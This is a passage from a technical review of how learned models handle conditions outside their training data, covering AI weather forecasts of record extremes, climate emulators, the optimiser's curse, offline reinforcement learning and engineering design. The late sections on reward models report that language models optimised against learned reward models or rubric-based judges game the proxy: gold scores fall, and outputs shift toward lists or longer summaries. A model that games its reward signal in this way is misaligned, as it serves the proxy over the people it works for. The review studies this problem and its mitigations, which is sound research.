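Researchers can also check a surrogate's sensitivities against those of a physical model. Weather forecasters have long used the adjoints of physical models to find where small changes in today's weather would most affect a forecast. *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in Europe in 2010.

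Their learned model, the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator, advances the weather by six hours at a time. If $x_0$ is the initial weather and $F$ is one step of the model, then $x_{k+1} = F(x_k)$, and a 36-hour forecast takes six steps. The researchers chose the average kinetic energy $K$ of the wind over the Bay of Biscay as the output. Its sensitivity to the initial weather follows from the chain rule:

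$$\frac{\partial K}{\partial x_0} = K'(x_6)\,F'(x_5)\,F'(x_4)\cdots F'(x_0).$$

The learned and physical models gave very similar maps, though the learned model's was smoother, with lower peaks. In both, the storm depended strongly on a narrow filament of moist air west of Portugal. The researchers then changed the initial weather in the most sensitive pattern, by amounts comparable to measurement error. This raised or lowered the storm's kinetic energy, which exceeded 200 m²/s², by up to 70 m²/s². The physical model had given a similar response. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) interprets the match as a sign that the learned model has captured fairly realistic dynamics, not just statistical associations.

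The comparison also revealed two possible faults in the learned model. Its forecast was sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, although the researchers know of no physical reason for this, and its surface pressure responded less than the physical model's. An ordinary accuracy score might not have revealed either one.

This is limited evidence about extrapolation. The comparison covered one storm and was visual, because the two models use different variables and grids. The storm was in the learned model's training data, though it made up only about 0.01% of the samples. Baño-Medina and colleagues hope to apply the method to forecasts beyond five days, where physical adjoints become unreliable because they assume that disturbances grow linearly. But a derivative from backpropagation also describes only the effect of a very small change.

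Other researchers already use learned models for such diagnoses. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) traces the error in a forecast of Hurricane Ian back to the initial conditions and finds that a slightly more southerly jet stream would have improved the forecast. The method requires knowing the storm's actual path, so it can explain a past error but not bound a future one. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) uses a learned model to search for the initial disturbances that most damage a cyclone forecast. The most sensitive region differed among the three cyclones studied, so forecasters would need to repeat the search for each storm.

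### How learned models respond to tiny disturbances

A model can respond realistically to disturbances of one size but not another. In physical models, tiny disturbances grow extremely fast, especially in storm clouds, and then spread to larger scales. This butterfly effect limits how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather, even with nearly perfect measurements. If errors instead doubled every day regardless of their size, measurements 1,000 times as accurate would extend forecasts by about ten days, and further improvements would extend them without limit.

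In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested the learned model Pangu-Weather. It failed to reproduce the fast initial growth of small disturbances, so anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that there is no limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted. When the disturbances were as large as current measurement errors, its results broadly agreed with those of physical models.

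The follow-up *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) compared six learned models with the physical model ICON. The researchers reduced initial uncertainties to 0.1% of their typical size and measured the variance of the wind across five forecasts. In the most detailed ICON simulation, this variance grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast growth. The other four models showed some, but it was spread evenly over the map instead of concentrated where it rained. Two of them, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, lost the fast growth when the researchers ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor, which suggests that it was numerical noise.

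After about two days, the variance grew at a similar rate in all the models. This slower growth dominates in real forecasts because measurement errors are still fairly large. The butterfly effect therefore does not yet limit weather prediction in practice (Sidik, 2023, *AI meets its match*). Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the effect would start to dominate if initial errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. A learned model could therefore greatly overstate the benefit of much better measurements.

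Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They tested this on a simplified model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at long time intervals, forecast well but lacked the butterfly effect. Networks of the same design trained on all the variables at short intervals showed similarly rapid error growth, but their forecast errors were about seven times as large. The researchers argue that the first group had learned the average effect of the fast processes but not the rapid error growth they cause.

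Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks with different time steps, showed the same trade-off. Small disturbances grew slowly in the 24-hour network, whose forecasts remained skilful for 9.3 days, but fast in the 1-hour network, whose forecasts remained skilful for only 2.0 days. Accumulated errors may explain part of this loss, because the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that this network's fast growth is the real butterfly effect, since the growth was not always strongest where it rained.

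Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four newer models designed to produce ensembles of forecasts. In all four, the differences between forecasts shifted to larger scales over time, as they should. They conclude that the models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales. At scales of about 400 km, however, three of the models started with differences already close to their maximum, so there was little growth to test. The fourth, a version of NeuralGCM, started with differences more than ten times too small, and they did not grow to the expected level. This study and the follow-up by Selz and Craig both used forecasts from a single starting date.

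### Why sensitivities do not bound the error

Sensitivities computed from a surrogate cannot bound its error. Adding 100 to every output of an accurate surrogate leaves its derivatives, Sobol indices and local-ensemble scores unchanged but raises its error to about 100. To turn derivatives into an error bound, a user also needs the error at some training point and a limit on the slope of the true function outside the data.

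An adjoint-weighted residual can detect the added 100 because it uses the governing equation. If that equation is linear and right, and the calculation is exact, the residual gives the exact error in the chosen output. For a nonlinear equation, a bound also requires a limit on the remainder. Liang and Liu derive such a limit for one class of reaction–diffusion equations and use it to prove which of two predictions is closer to the solution on a given grid.

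Sensitivity analysis is more useful for deciding what to check or measure next. An engineer can run a simulation where a prediction depends strongly on an input that is out of range, or investigate a dependence that has no physical explanation. Madras and colleagues used their score to choose which images to label and add to a small training set. Error fell faster than with randomly chosen images, both for handwritten digits and for pictures of clothing.

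## How do learned weather and climate models handle unprecedented conditions?

Learned and physics-based weather models can be compared directly, because both forecast the same events and researchers can check the results within days. Physics-based models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, which apply equally to record-breaking conditions. Most learned models learn only from examples of past weather.

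The training examples usually come from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis combines past observations with a physical model to reconstruct the whole atmosphere at regular intervals. Developers typically train a network to predict each state from the one six hours before, and they repeat this step for longer forecasts, as in the forecast of Xynthia.

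### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained FourCastNet with and without the strongest tropical cyclones. They deleted every state with air pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this removed roughly the storms of categories 3 to 5, and a quarter of the data in total. For comparison, they made another dataset by deleting a quarter of the data at random while keeping all the strong storms. They trained five networks on each dataset and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

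Networks trained on strong cyclones forecast intensification fairly well but somewhat underestimated it. Networks trained without strong cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that the storm would weaken.

The spread of the forecasts did not indicate this error. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the researchers produced 255 forecasts by running five networks from 51 slightly different starting states. When the networks were trained on the full data, almost all the forecasts reached Category 5. When the strong storms were left out of training, every forecast stayed above 980 hPa for five days, which corresponds to a moderate Category 3 storm. These forecasts were wrong in the same way because the networks all lacked the same examples. Across the 20 storms, no forecast reached the lowest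 observed pressure, and the few that fell to 970 hPa did so only because the simulation had become unstable.

Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the problem either. The networks performed about equally well on global weather, cyclone tracks and weaker cyclones, whether or not they had trained on strong storms. A physical check would not have helped much more. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the wind speed $V$ around a cyclone approximately satisfies

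$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV,$$

where $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ the distance from the centre, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, and $f$ a measure of the Earth's rotation. The cyclones in ERA5 satisfy this balance. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts violated it to a similar degree with both kinds of training data, so the size of the violation could not distinguish the good forecasts from the bad ones.

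The networks partly generalized from one ocean to another. When the researchers removed strong cyclones only from the Western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic, the networks forecast intensification for every test storm in that ocean, often to below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. Strong storms outside the tropics did not improve the forecasts, even though the training data contained many with equally low pressures. Those storms draw their energy from a different process, and their winds depend less closely on pressure. Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, but they expect other learned models to have the same weakness because those models learn in a similar way.

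### Dubai's record rainfall

A local record is not necessarily an extrapolation for a global model. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found this for a storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. According to ERA5, the area received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, while the highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. The learned models GraphCast and AIFS both forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead.

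The models could have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai or learned from stronger storms of the same type elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. To find out which, they trained GraphCast further on data in which they capped the rainfall of similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm per 12 hours and left the Dubai data unchanged. GraphCast then forecast only slightly more than 30 mm for the 2024 storm, but still predicted the wind and pressure patterns correctly.

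This is good evidence that the Dubai forecast depended on storms elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate, because the altered data both lacked heavy rainfall and contained powerful storms with falsely low rainfall, which trained the model to cap its rainfall forecasts.

GraphCast also had trouble with extremes inside its global training range. The researchers examined the five heaviest rainfalls of this type in the northern mid-latitudes between 2020 and 2023. Each exceeded 90 mm in 12 hours, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. This is partly because learned models tend to smooth out small features, especially in longer forecasts. For Dubai, a third model, FuXi, predicted about 25 mm five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead.

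### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with the physics-based model HRES on a much larger set of events. HRES is a single high-resolution forecast by ECMWF. For each land grid cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 as the records. In 2020, ERA5 values broke these records in 162,751 cases of heat, 32,991 of cold and 53,345 of wind.

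The learned models were mostly more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at almost every forecast length, with its largest advantage in short forecasts. The learned models consistently forecast hot records as too cool, cold records as too warm and windy records as too calm. They also forecast too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the old record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near that record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

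Two research groups disputed this conclusion in October 2026. They pointed out that a model trained with squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which is too low whenever the outcome is extreme. Suppose the possible temperatures for tomorrow follow a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the old record is 40°C. A perfect forecast of the average is 38°C. Days that break the record average 41.1°C, so the forecast is 3.1°C too low on those days. On days above 42°C, it is 4.7°C too low on average. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the forecast of the average is perfect and involves no extrapolation. HRES simulates a single possible future instead of an average, so it can reach extreme values more easily.

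Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by also comparing forecasts in cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was still more accurate. But the result of such comparisons can depend on which dataset the forecasts are judged against. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. For heat and cold records two days ahead, the three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when judged against ERA5, but HRES did best when judged against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. For observed wind records, HRES had the smallest errors against both datasets.

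The objection does not apply to the FourCastNet experiment, because its networks were trained by the same method and differed only in their data. The networks trained on strong cyclones forecast such storms much better than the others did.

### Does the spread of a learned ensemble warn of records?

Newer learned models produce an ensemble of possible futures instead of one average. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather because they learn from the same data. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on record heat in 2022. They compared the two models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, with and without a statistical correction fitted to earlier forecasts.

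The table shows how much each ensemble reduced the Brier score relative to the raw ECMWF ensemble when forecasting record heat three days ahead. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The last column gives the share of records hotter than every ensemble member in forecasts of up to five days.

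| Ensemble | Reduction in Brier score | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | – | 39% to 45% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 9% to 16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11% to 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9% to 17% |

Most of the records fell within the learned ensembles' spread, and the ensembles' probabilities were close to the actual frequencies. Records occurred 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted, compared with 1.48 times for the raw ECMWF ensemble and 0.72 times for the corrected one. The corrected ensemble missed few records partly because it predicted too many. When London broke its temperature record on 19 July 2022, the observed temperature was above every member of the raw ECMWF ensemble in the forecasts made 36 and 12 hours earlier. The learned ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

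The spread was a much less reliable warning at individual weather stations. Of the records from 5,778 stations, 50% to 52% were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, and 62% to 63% were hotter than every member of ECMWF's. The learned ensembles again had better Brier scores than ECMWF's. The forecasts describe conditions in grid cells, which may differ from those at a station.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles at thresholds ranging from the old record to two standard deviations beyond it, based on the year-to-year variation in monthly extremes. Their main score measures errors in the part of the forecast distribution beyond the threshold, counting both false alarms and missed events. For heat forecasts two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than ECMWF's at the old record and 55% to 62% better at the furthest threshold.

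At the furthest threshold, most of the learned ensembles' improvement over ECMWF's ensemble came from cases that stayed below it, because ECMWF's ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Only 28 cases, some possibly from the same heatwave, passed the threshold, and in those WeatherNext 2's forecast distribution had an 18% larger error than ECMWF's. The improvement therefore does not mean that the learned ensembles got better at predicting heat as it became more extreme.

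All four learned ensembles also did better than ECMWF in cases where extreme cold occurred. For wind, one was worse than ECMWF throughout, and two others lost their advantage at the most extreme threshold in ten-day forecasts.

These results also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. In 2022, ERA5 had 622,799 cases of record heat and ECMWF's operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis for their main results. When they used ERA5 instead, the ECMWF ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some forecast lengths. Differences in data and thresholds may also explain why ECMWF's ensemble predicted too few records in one study and far too many extreme ones in the other.

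Neither study shows that learned models can forecast events without precedent anywhere in their training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that a local record may resemble conditions in a global model's training data from elsewhere, as in Dubai. Wessel and colleagues do not rule out limits to extrapolation.

### Learned ensembles and tropical cyclones

For tropical cyclones, learned ensembles now forecast location better than intensity. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 178 cyclones. In 2025, WeatherNext 2 gave the observed positions a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be compared. But its peak winds were too weak in short and medium-length forecasts, and its spread was not well calibrated.

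The weak winds may come partly from the training data, because ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* supports this explanation. Its model, WeatherNext Cyclones, was also trained on a database of historical cyclones, and its forecasts of track, intensity and size for storms from 2023 to 2025 were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later. It can run ensembles of 1,000 members instead of the usual 50, and the larger ensembles captured rare events better.

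Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better overall than physics-based models between 2020 and 2024, but *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that it did worse than those models on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

### Learned components in a warmer climate

Climate models have to simulate conditions that no one has observed. They usually divide the atmosphere into cells 50 to 100 km wide, but clouds can be a few hundred metres across, so a separate component estimates the effect of clouds on each cell. *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine, 2018) replaced this component with a neural network trained on one year of a more detailed simulation of an ocean-covered planet. The resulting climate model ran stably for years and closely reproduced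 the detailed simulation's climate.

The network failed when the researchers made the sea surface 4°C warmer everywhere. The band of strong heating near the equator became blurred, and unrealistic patterns appeared in the lower atmosphere. A network trained only on the warmer climate worked near the equator in the original climate but failed at the poles, which were colder than anything in its training data. A third network, trained on both climates, worked in both and at the temperatures in between.

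Training on a simulated warm climate is possible only if someone can already simulate that climate well. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) instead rewrote the network's inputs so that warming changes their distribution as little as possible. For example, the amount of water vapour in the air can be replaced by relative humidity, which is that amount as a percentage of the most the air can hold. Air can hold about 7% more vapour for each degree of warming, so after 4°C of warming, air at 80% relative humidity contains $1.07^4 = 1.31$ times as much vapour as before. That amount may be outside the training range, but the relative humidity is still 80%.

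In symbols, suppose the heating by clouds depends on the amount of vapour $q$ and the temperature $T$ only through the relative humidity:

$$f(q, T) = \phi\!\left(\frac{q}{q_{\text{sat}}(T)}\right),$$

where $q_{\text{sat}}(T)$ is the most vapour that air can hold at temperature $T$. A network that has learned $\phi$ between 0 and 1 can then make predictions for a warmer climate without extrapolating. The real relation also depends on how temperature changes with height. For this, the researchers replaced temperature with the buoyancy of a rising plume of air, which depends on how warm the plume is compared with its surroundings. Warming shifts both by similar amounts, so the buoyancy changes much less than the temperature.

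Beucler and colleagues chose the new inputs by training networks on a climate 4°C colder than the reference and testing them on the reference climate. They then tested the chosen inputs on a climate 4°C warmer than the reference, which is 8°C warmer than the training climate. The method maintained high accuracy across three atmospheric models, though they tested one of these over a gap of only 4°C. They compared the network's outputs with stored simulation data, so they did not test what happens when a climate model runs with the network for years and the network's errors affect its later inputs.

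The method works only if the relation between the new inputs and the output stays nearly the same as the climate warms. Physical knowledge can make this plausible, but data from the present climate cannot confirm it. *CERA* (2025) tests a related approach on a 4°C warming and suggests a more modest use, which is to train on recent decades and predict the limited warming of the next few.

*Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) reports a more recent and better result than that of Rasp and colleagues. Han and colleagues trained a network only on simulations with present-day sea temperatures and put it into a climate model with realistic continents. With the sea 4°C warmer, the model ran stably for a decade and accurately reproduced the changes in circulation and extreme rainfall.

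### Emulators and the warming trend

Climate emulators replace the whole atmospheric model with a learned or partly learned one. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) compares several of them on a common task. Each receives the observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice from 1979 to 2024 and simulates the atmosphere above. The emulators may not use carbon dioxide as an input, so they have to predict the warming of the air from the sea and ice alone.

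In this test, the emulator ACE2.1-ERA5 failed to reproduce the historical warming of near-surface air, while NeuralGCM, ArchesWeatherGen and DLESyM captured most of it. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) describes a related problem in earlier versions of ACE that did take carbon dioxide as an input. They appear to have relied more on its steady rise than on sea temperature. Both rose together in the training data, so either could explain the trend. If a user raised the sea temperature by 4°C without changing the carbon dioxide, such an emulator could predict too little warming.

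The same paper reports that hiding some of the input variables during training made training more stable and improved forecasts within the training period. Combined with removing the global mean, it also improved results on climate data outside the training set. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) cautions that a credible climate model must both reproduce the past and respond correctly to conditions outside its training distribution.

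## What happens when an optimiser chooses the inputs?

An optimiser is a procedure that searches for the input with the best score. When it relies on a learned predictor, as when engineers use a surrogate to look for the best design, it can favour inputs whose predicted scores are too high. The search also tends to move outside the training data, where the predictor's errors are larger. A record storm, by contrast, falls outside a weather model's training data by chance.

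### The optimiser's curse

Suppose 1,000 options all have a true value of 0, and a predictor scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the 1,000 averages 3.2. The option with the best score usually has a large positive error, so its true value tends to be lower than its score. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. The highest of three scores averages 0.85, and the highest of a million averages about 4.9. For a large number of options $N$, the average is close to $\sqrt{2\log N}$, so a longer search inflates the best score slowly but without limit.

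The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. For three options whose true values are 1 apart, the best score overstates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average, and the choice is correct 73% of the time. If the values are 3 apart, the overstatement is 0.07 and the choice is correct 98% of the time. These figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), whose original simulation had understated the effect.

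Choosing the best score can still be worthwhile. Suppose the true values of the 1,000 options also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. The best score then averages 4.6 and the true value of that option averages 2.3. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement for $K$ candidates as

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects true differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. Here $h^2$ is one half, so the overstatement is $0.5 \times 1.41 \times 3.24 = 2.3$.

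Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which moves each score towards the average of all the options. In this example it halves every score, and the highest score then matches that option's true value on average. But applying the correction requires knowing how large the errors are, and the user can estimate this from held-out examples only for inputs similar to those examples.

### Searching beyond the data

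A search can go wrong even without random errors. Suppose the benefit of a dose $x$ is $4x - x^2$, and the training doses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best-fitting straight line is $3x + 1/6$, which is within 0.17 of the true benefit at every training dose. Because the line always rises, an optimiser using it chooses the largest dose allowed.

| Largest dose allowed | Predicted benefit | True benefit |
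|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 30.2 | −60 |

A little extrapolation helps here, because the best dose is 2. Beyond that, the predicted benefit keeps rising while the true benefit falls.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a similar case for a predictor that is accurate, stable and calibrated on data from randomly assigned treatments. The treatment the predictor ranks highest has no benefit. As in the earlier cubic example, held-out data do not reveal the error.

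### Offline reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a computer learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that earn as much reward as possible. Many methods train a predictor $Q(s, a)$ of the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. If the action earns a reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, training moves $Q(s, a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. The maximum makes the optimiser part of the training itself.

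Offline methods learn only from a fixed record of past actions. If the record contains no example of some action in state $s'$, the predicted value of that action is an extrapolation. If this value is too high, the maximum over actions can select it, and the error then enters the training target for the previous state. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this extrapolation error.

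The error can build up. Suppose every reward is zero, so every true value is zero, but the predictor always values some unrecorded action 1 unit above the recorded ones. The predicted value $q$ of a recorded action then settles where $q = \gamma(q + 1)$, which gives $q = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. This is 9 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 99 for $\gamma = 0.99$. A system that could try the unrecorded action would receive no reward and correct the estimate.

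The 2018 paper's remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, trains a second model to generate actions that resemble the recorded ones, and chooses only from those. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared offline methods on several Atari games, using data from a single policy. The existing methods did worse than that policy. A batch-constrained method outperformed them all, and the strongest methods also had the most stable value estimates.

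### Designing proteins and wings

Protein engineers often train a predictor on measured proteins and use it to propose new ones, so the proposals depend on the training data. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) extends conformal prediction to this case, which the weighted method of Tibshirani and colleagues does not cover.

For each training protein, the extended method calculates the probability that the design procedure would have proposed it after learning from all the other proteins and the new one. The protein's weight is this probability divided by its probability under the training distribution. With these weights, the intervals have their stated coverage for any regression model, although the method can require retraining the predictor many times. As with ordinary weighting, the training distribution must give positive probability to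 every design the procedure might propose.

*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well optimisers design aircraft wings with a surrogate. Each wing has 38 design variables and is scored by its lift-to-drag ratio. The surrogate scores a wing in about a second, while a fluid simulation takes about 30 processor-core hours on average. Each search could use up to 4,096 surrogate predictions and 32 simulations.

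About 60% of the 6,629 simulation requests produced no score, mostly because the software could not build a grid around the wing or the flow calculation did not finish. The surrogate had learned only from successful simulations, and it often gave high scores to wings that failed, though a failure does not prove that a wing was physically impossible. Classifiers trained to predict failures were also unreliable on the optimisers' proposals. Given a random failure and a random success, they ranked the two correctly with probability 0.65 to 0.71 on the original data and 0.41 to 0.75 on the proposals, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

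Yang and colleagues compared three versions of one optimiser, each in 30 searches. One simulated the 32 wings the surrogate ranked highest, in order, and another used the simulation results only to choose the next wing from a fixed list. Each of these ended with a working wing in 9 searches. The third used the results to generate new designs and succeeded in 26. When the first two succeeded, their wings were slightly better, with an average ratio of 33.2 compared with 33.0 at the middle of three lift settings. The versions also spread their surrogate predictions differently over the search, so feedback may not explain the whole difference.

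### Reward models

Developers of language models often train a reward model, which predicts how much people will approve of a response. It usually learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. Developers then use its score to optimise the responses. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model generates $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses. No governing equation describes human approval, so a developer cannot check a score by calculating a residual.

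Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising against a learned reward model goes wrong. Because human judgments are expensive, they treated the scores from a large "gold" reward model as the true scores and trained smaller reward models on them. As they optimised against a smaller model, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

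They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which increases as the distribution of responses moves away from that of the original language model. For best-of-$n$ sampling it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

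The optimiser's curse alone would not explain the decline in the gold score. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would rise more slowly than the predicted score but would never decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may continue to give longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

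Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles prevent this. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. The models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but disagreed more about responses that had been optimised against one of them. In the summarisation task, a larger reward model scored summaries chosen by best-of-$n$ higher than the original language model's summaries 85.3% of the time when a single reward model was used to choose them, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble whose members came from different pretraining runs.

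The ensembles did not correct errors that all their members shared. In one task, about 8% of the training responses were lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about 50% of the model's responses were. In another task, summaries doubled in length. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had reported more favourable results, but it used artificial labels instead of human ones. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that maximises the members' average reward. Adding members therefore does not remove bias in that average.

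The same rise and fall occurs when a language model acts as the judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, using rewards from a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. A stronger judge also graded the models' answers to unfamiliar questions. In the medical test, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined. In the science test, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

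Their remedy leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion does not always earn a reward. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's score by up to 7 points without any extra judging. But in the science test, the score still fell by at least 16 points from its peak.

### Penalising uncertainty

A pessimistic optimiser subtracts a penalty from each score according to its uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common rules for ensembles are special cases or approximations of one formula:

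$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Here $r$ ranges over the members' scores, and $\beta$ is a setting unrelated to the coefficient above. A very large $\beta$ gives the average score, and a very small one gives the lowest. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

Suppose eight members of an ensemble give a response a score of 1 and two give it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. With $\beta = 1$, the full formula gives 0.18 and the normal approximation gives 0.28. With $\beta = 0.1$, the full formula gives −0.84 and the approximation gives −2.6, which is far below any member's score. The paper is purely theoretical, and it notes that the formula is only as good as the uncertainty estimate.

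Pessimism fails if the members agree on a wrong trend. In the dose example, suppose three straight lines have slopes of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. The standard deviation of their predictions grows by 0.1 per unit of dose, so the mean minus two standard deviations still rises by 2.8 per unit. The optimiser would still choose a dose of 10.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, base the penalty instead on how unfamiliar a response is. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and use its error on a new response as the penalty. They trained this network only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for best-of-$n$ sampling, first at the best $n$ and then at $n = 512$.

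| Problems | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three sets. On the two unfamiliar sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. Much of the benefit therefore came from choosing typical responses rather than correcting the reward model. In one example, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer from near the top of 1,000 candidates to near the bottom, probably because the answer lacked the required format.

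The method needs no new human labels, and calculating the penalty takes about as much computation as calculating the reward. The penalty's strength is hard to choose without correct answers to compare against. On GSM8K, accuracy at $n = 512$ was 81.0% with the best strength tested and 72.5% with a weak penalty. A more accurate small network did not help, because it also reproduced the features of unusual responses.

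### Staying near the data

Developers can also limit how far the optimiser moves from the original distribution. In reinforcement learning, they usually do this by reducing the reward in proportion to the KL divergence from that distribution. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

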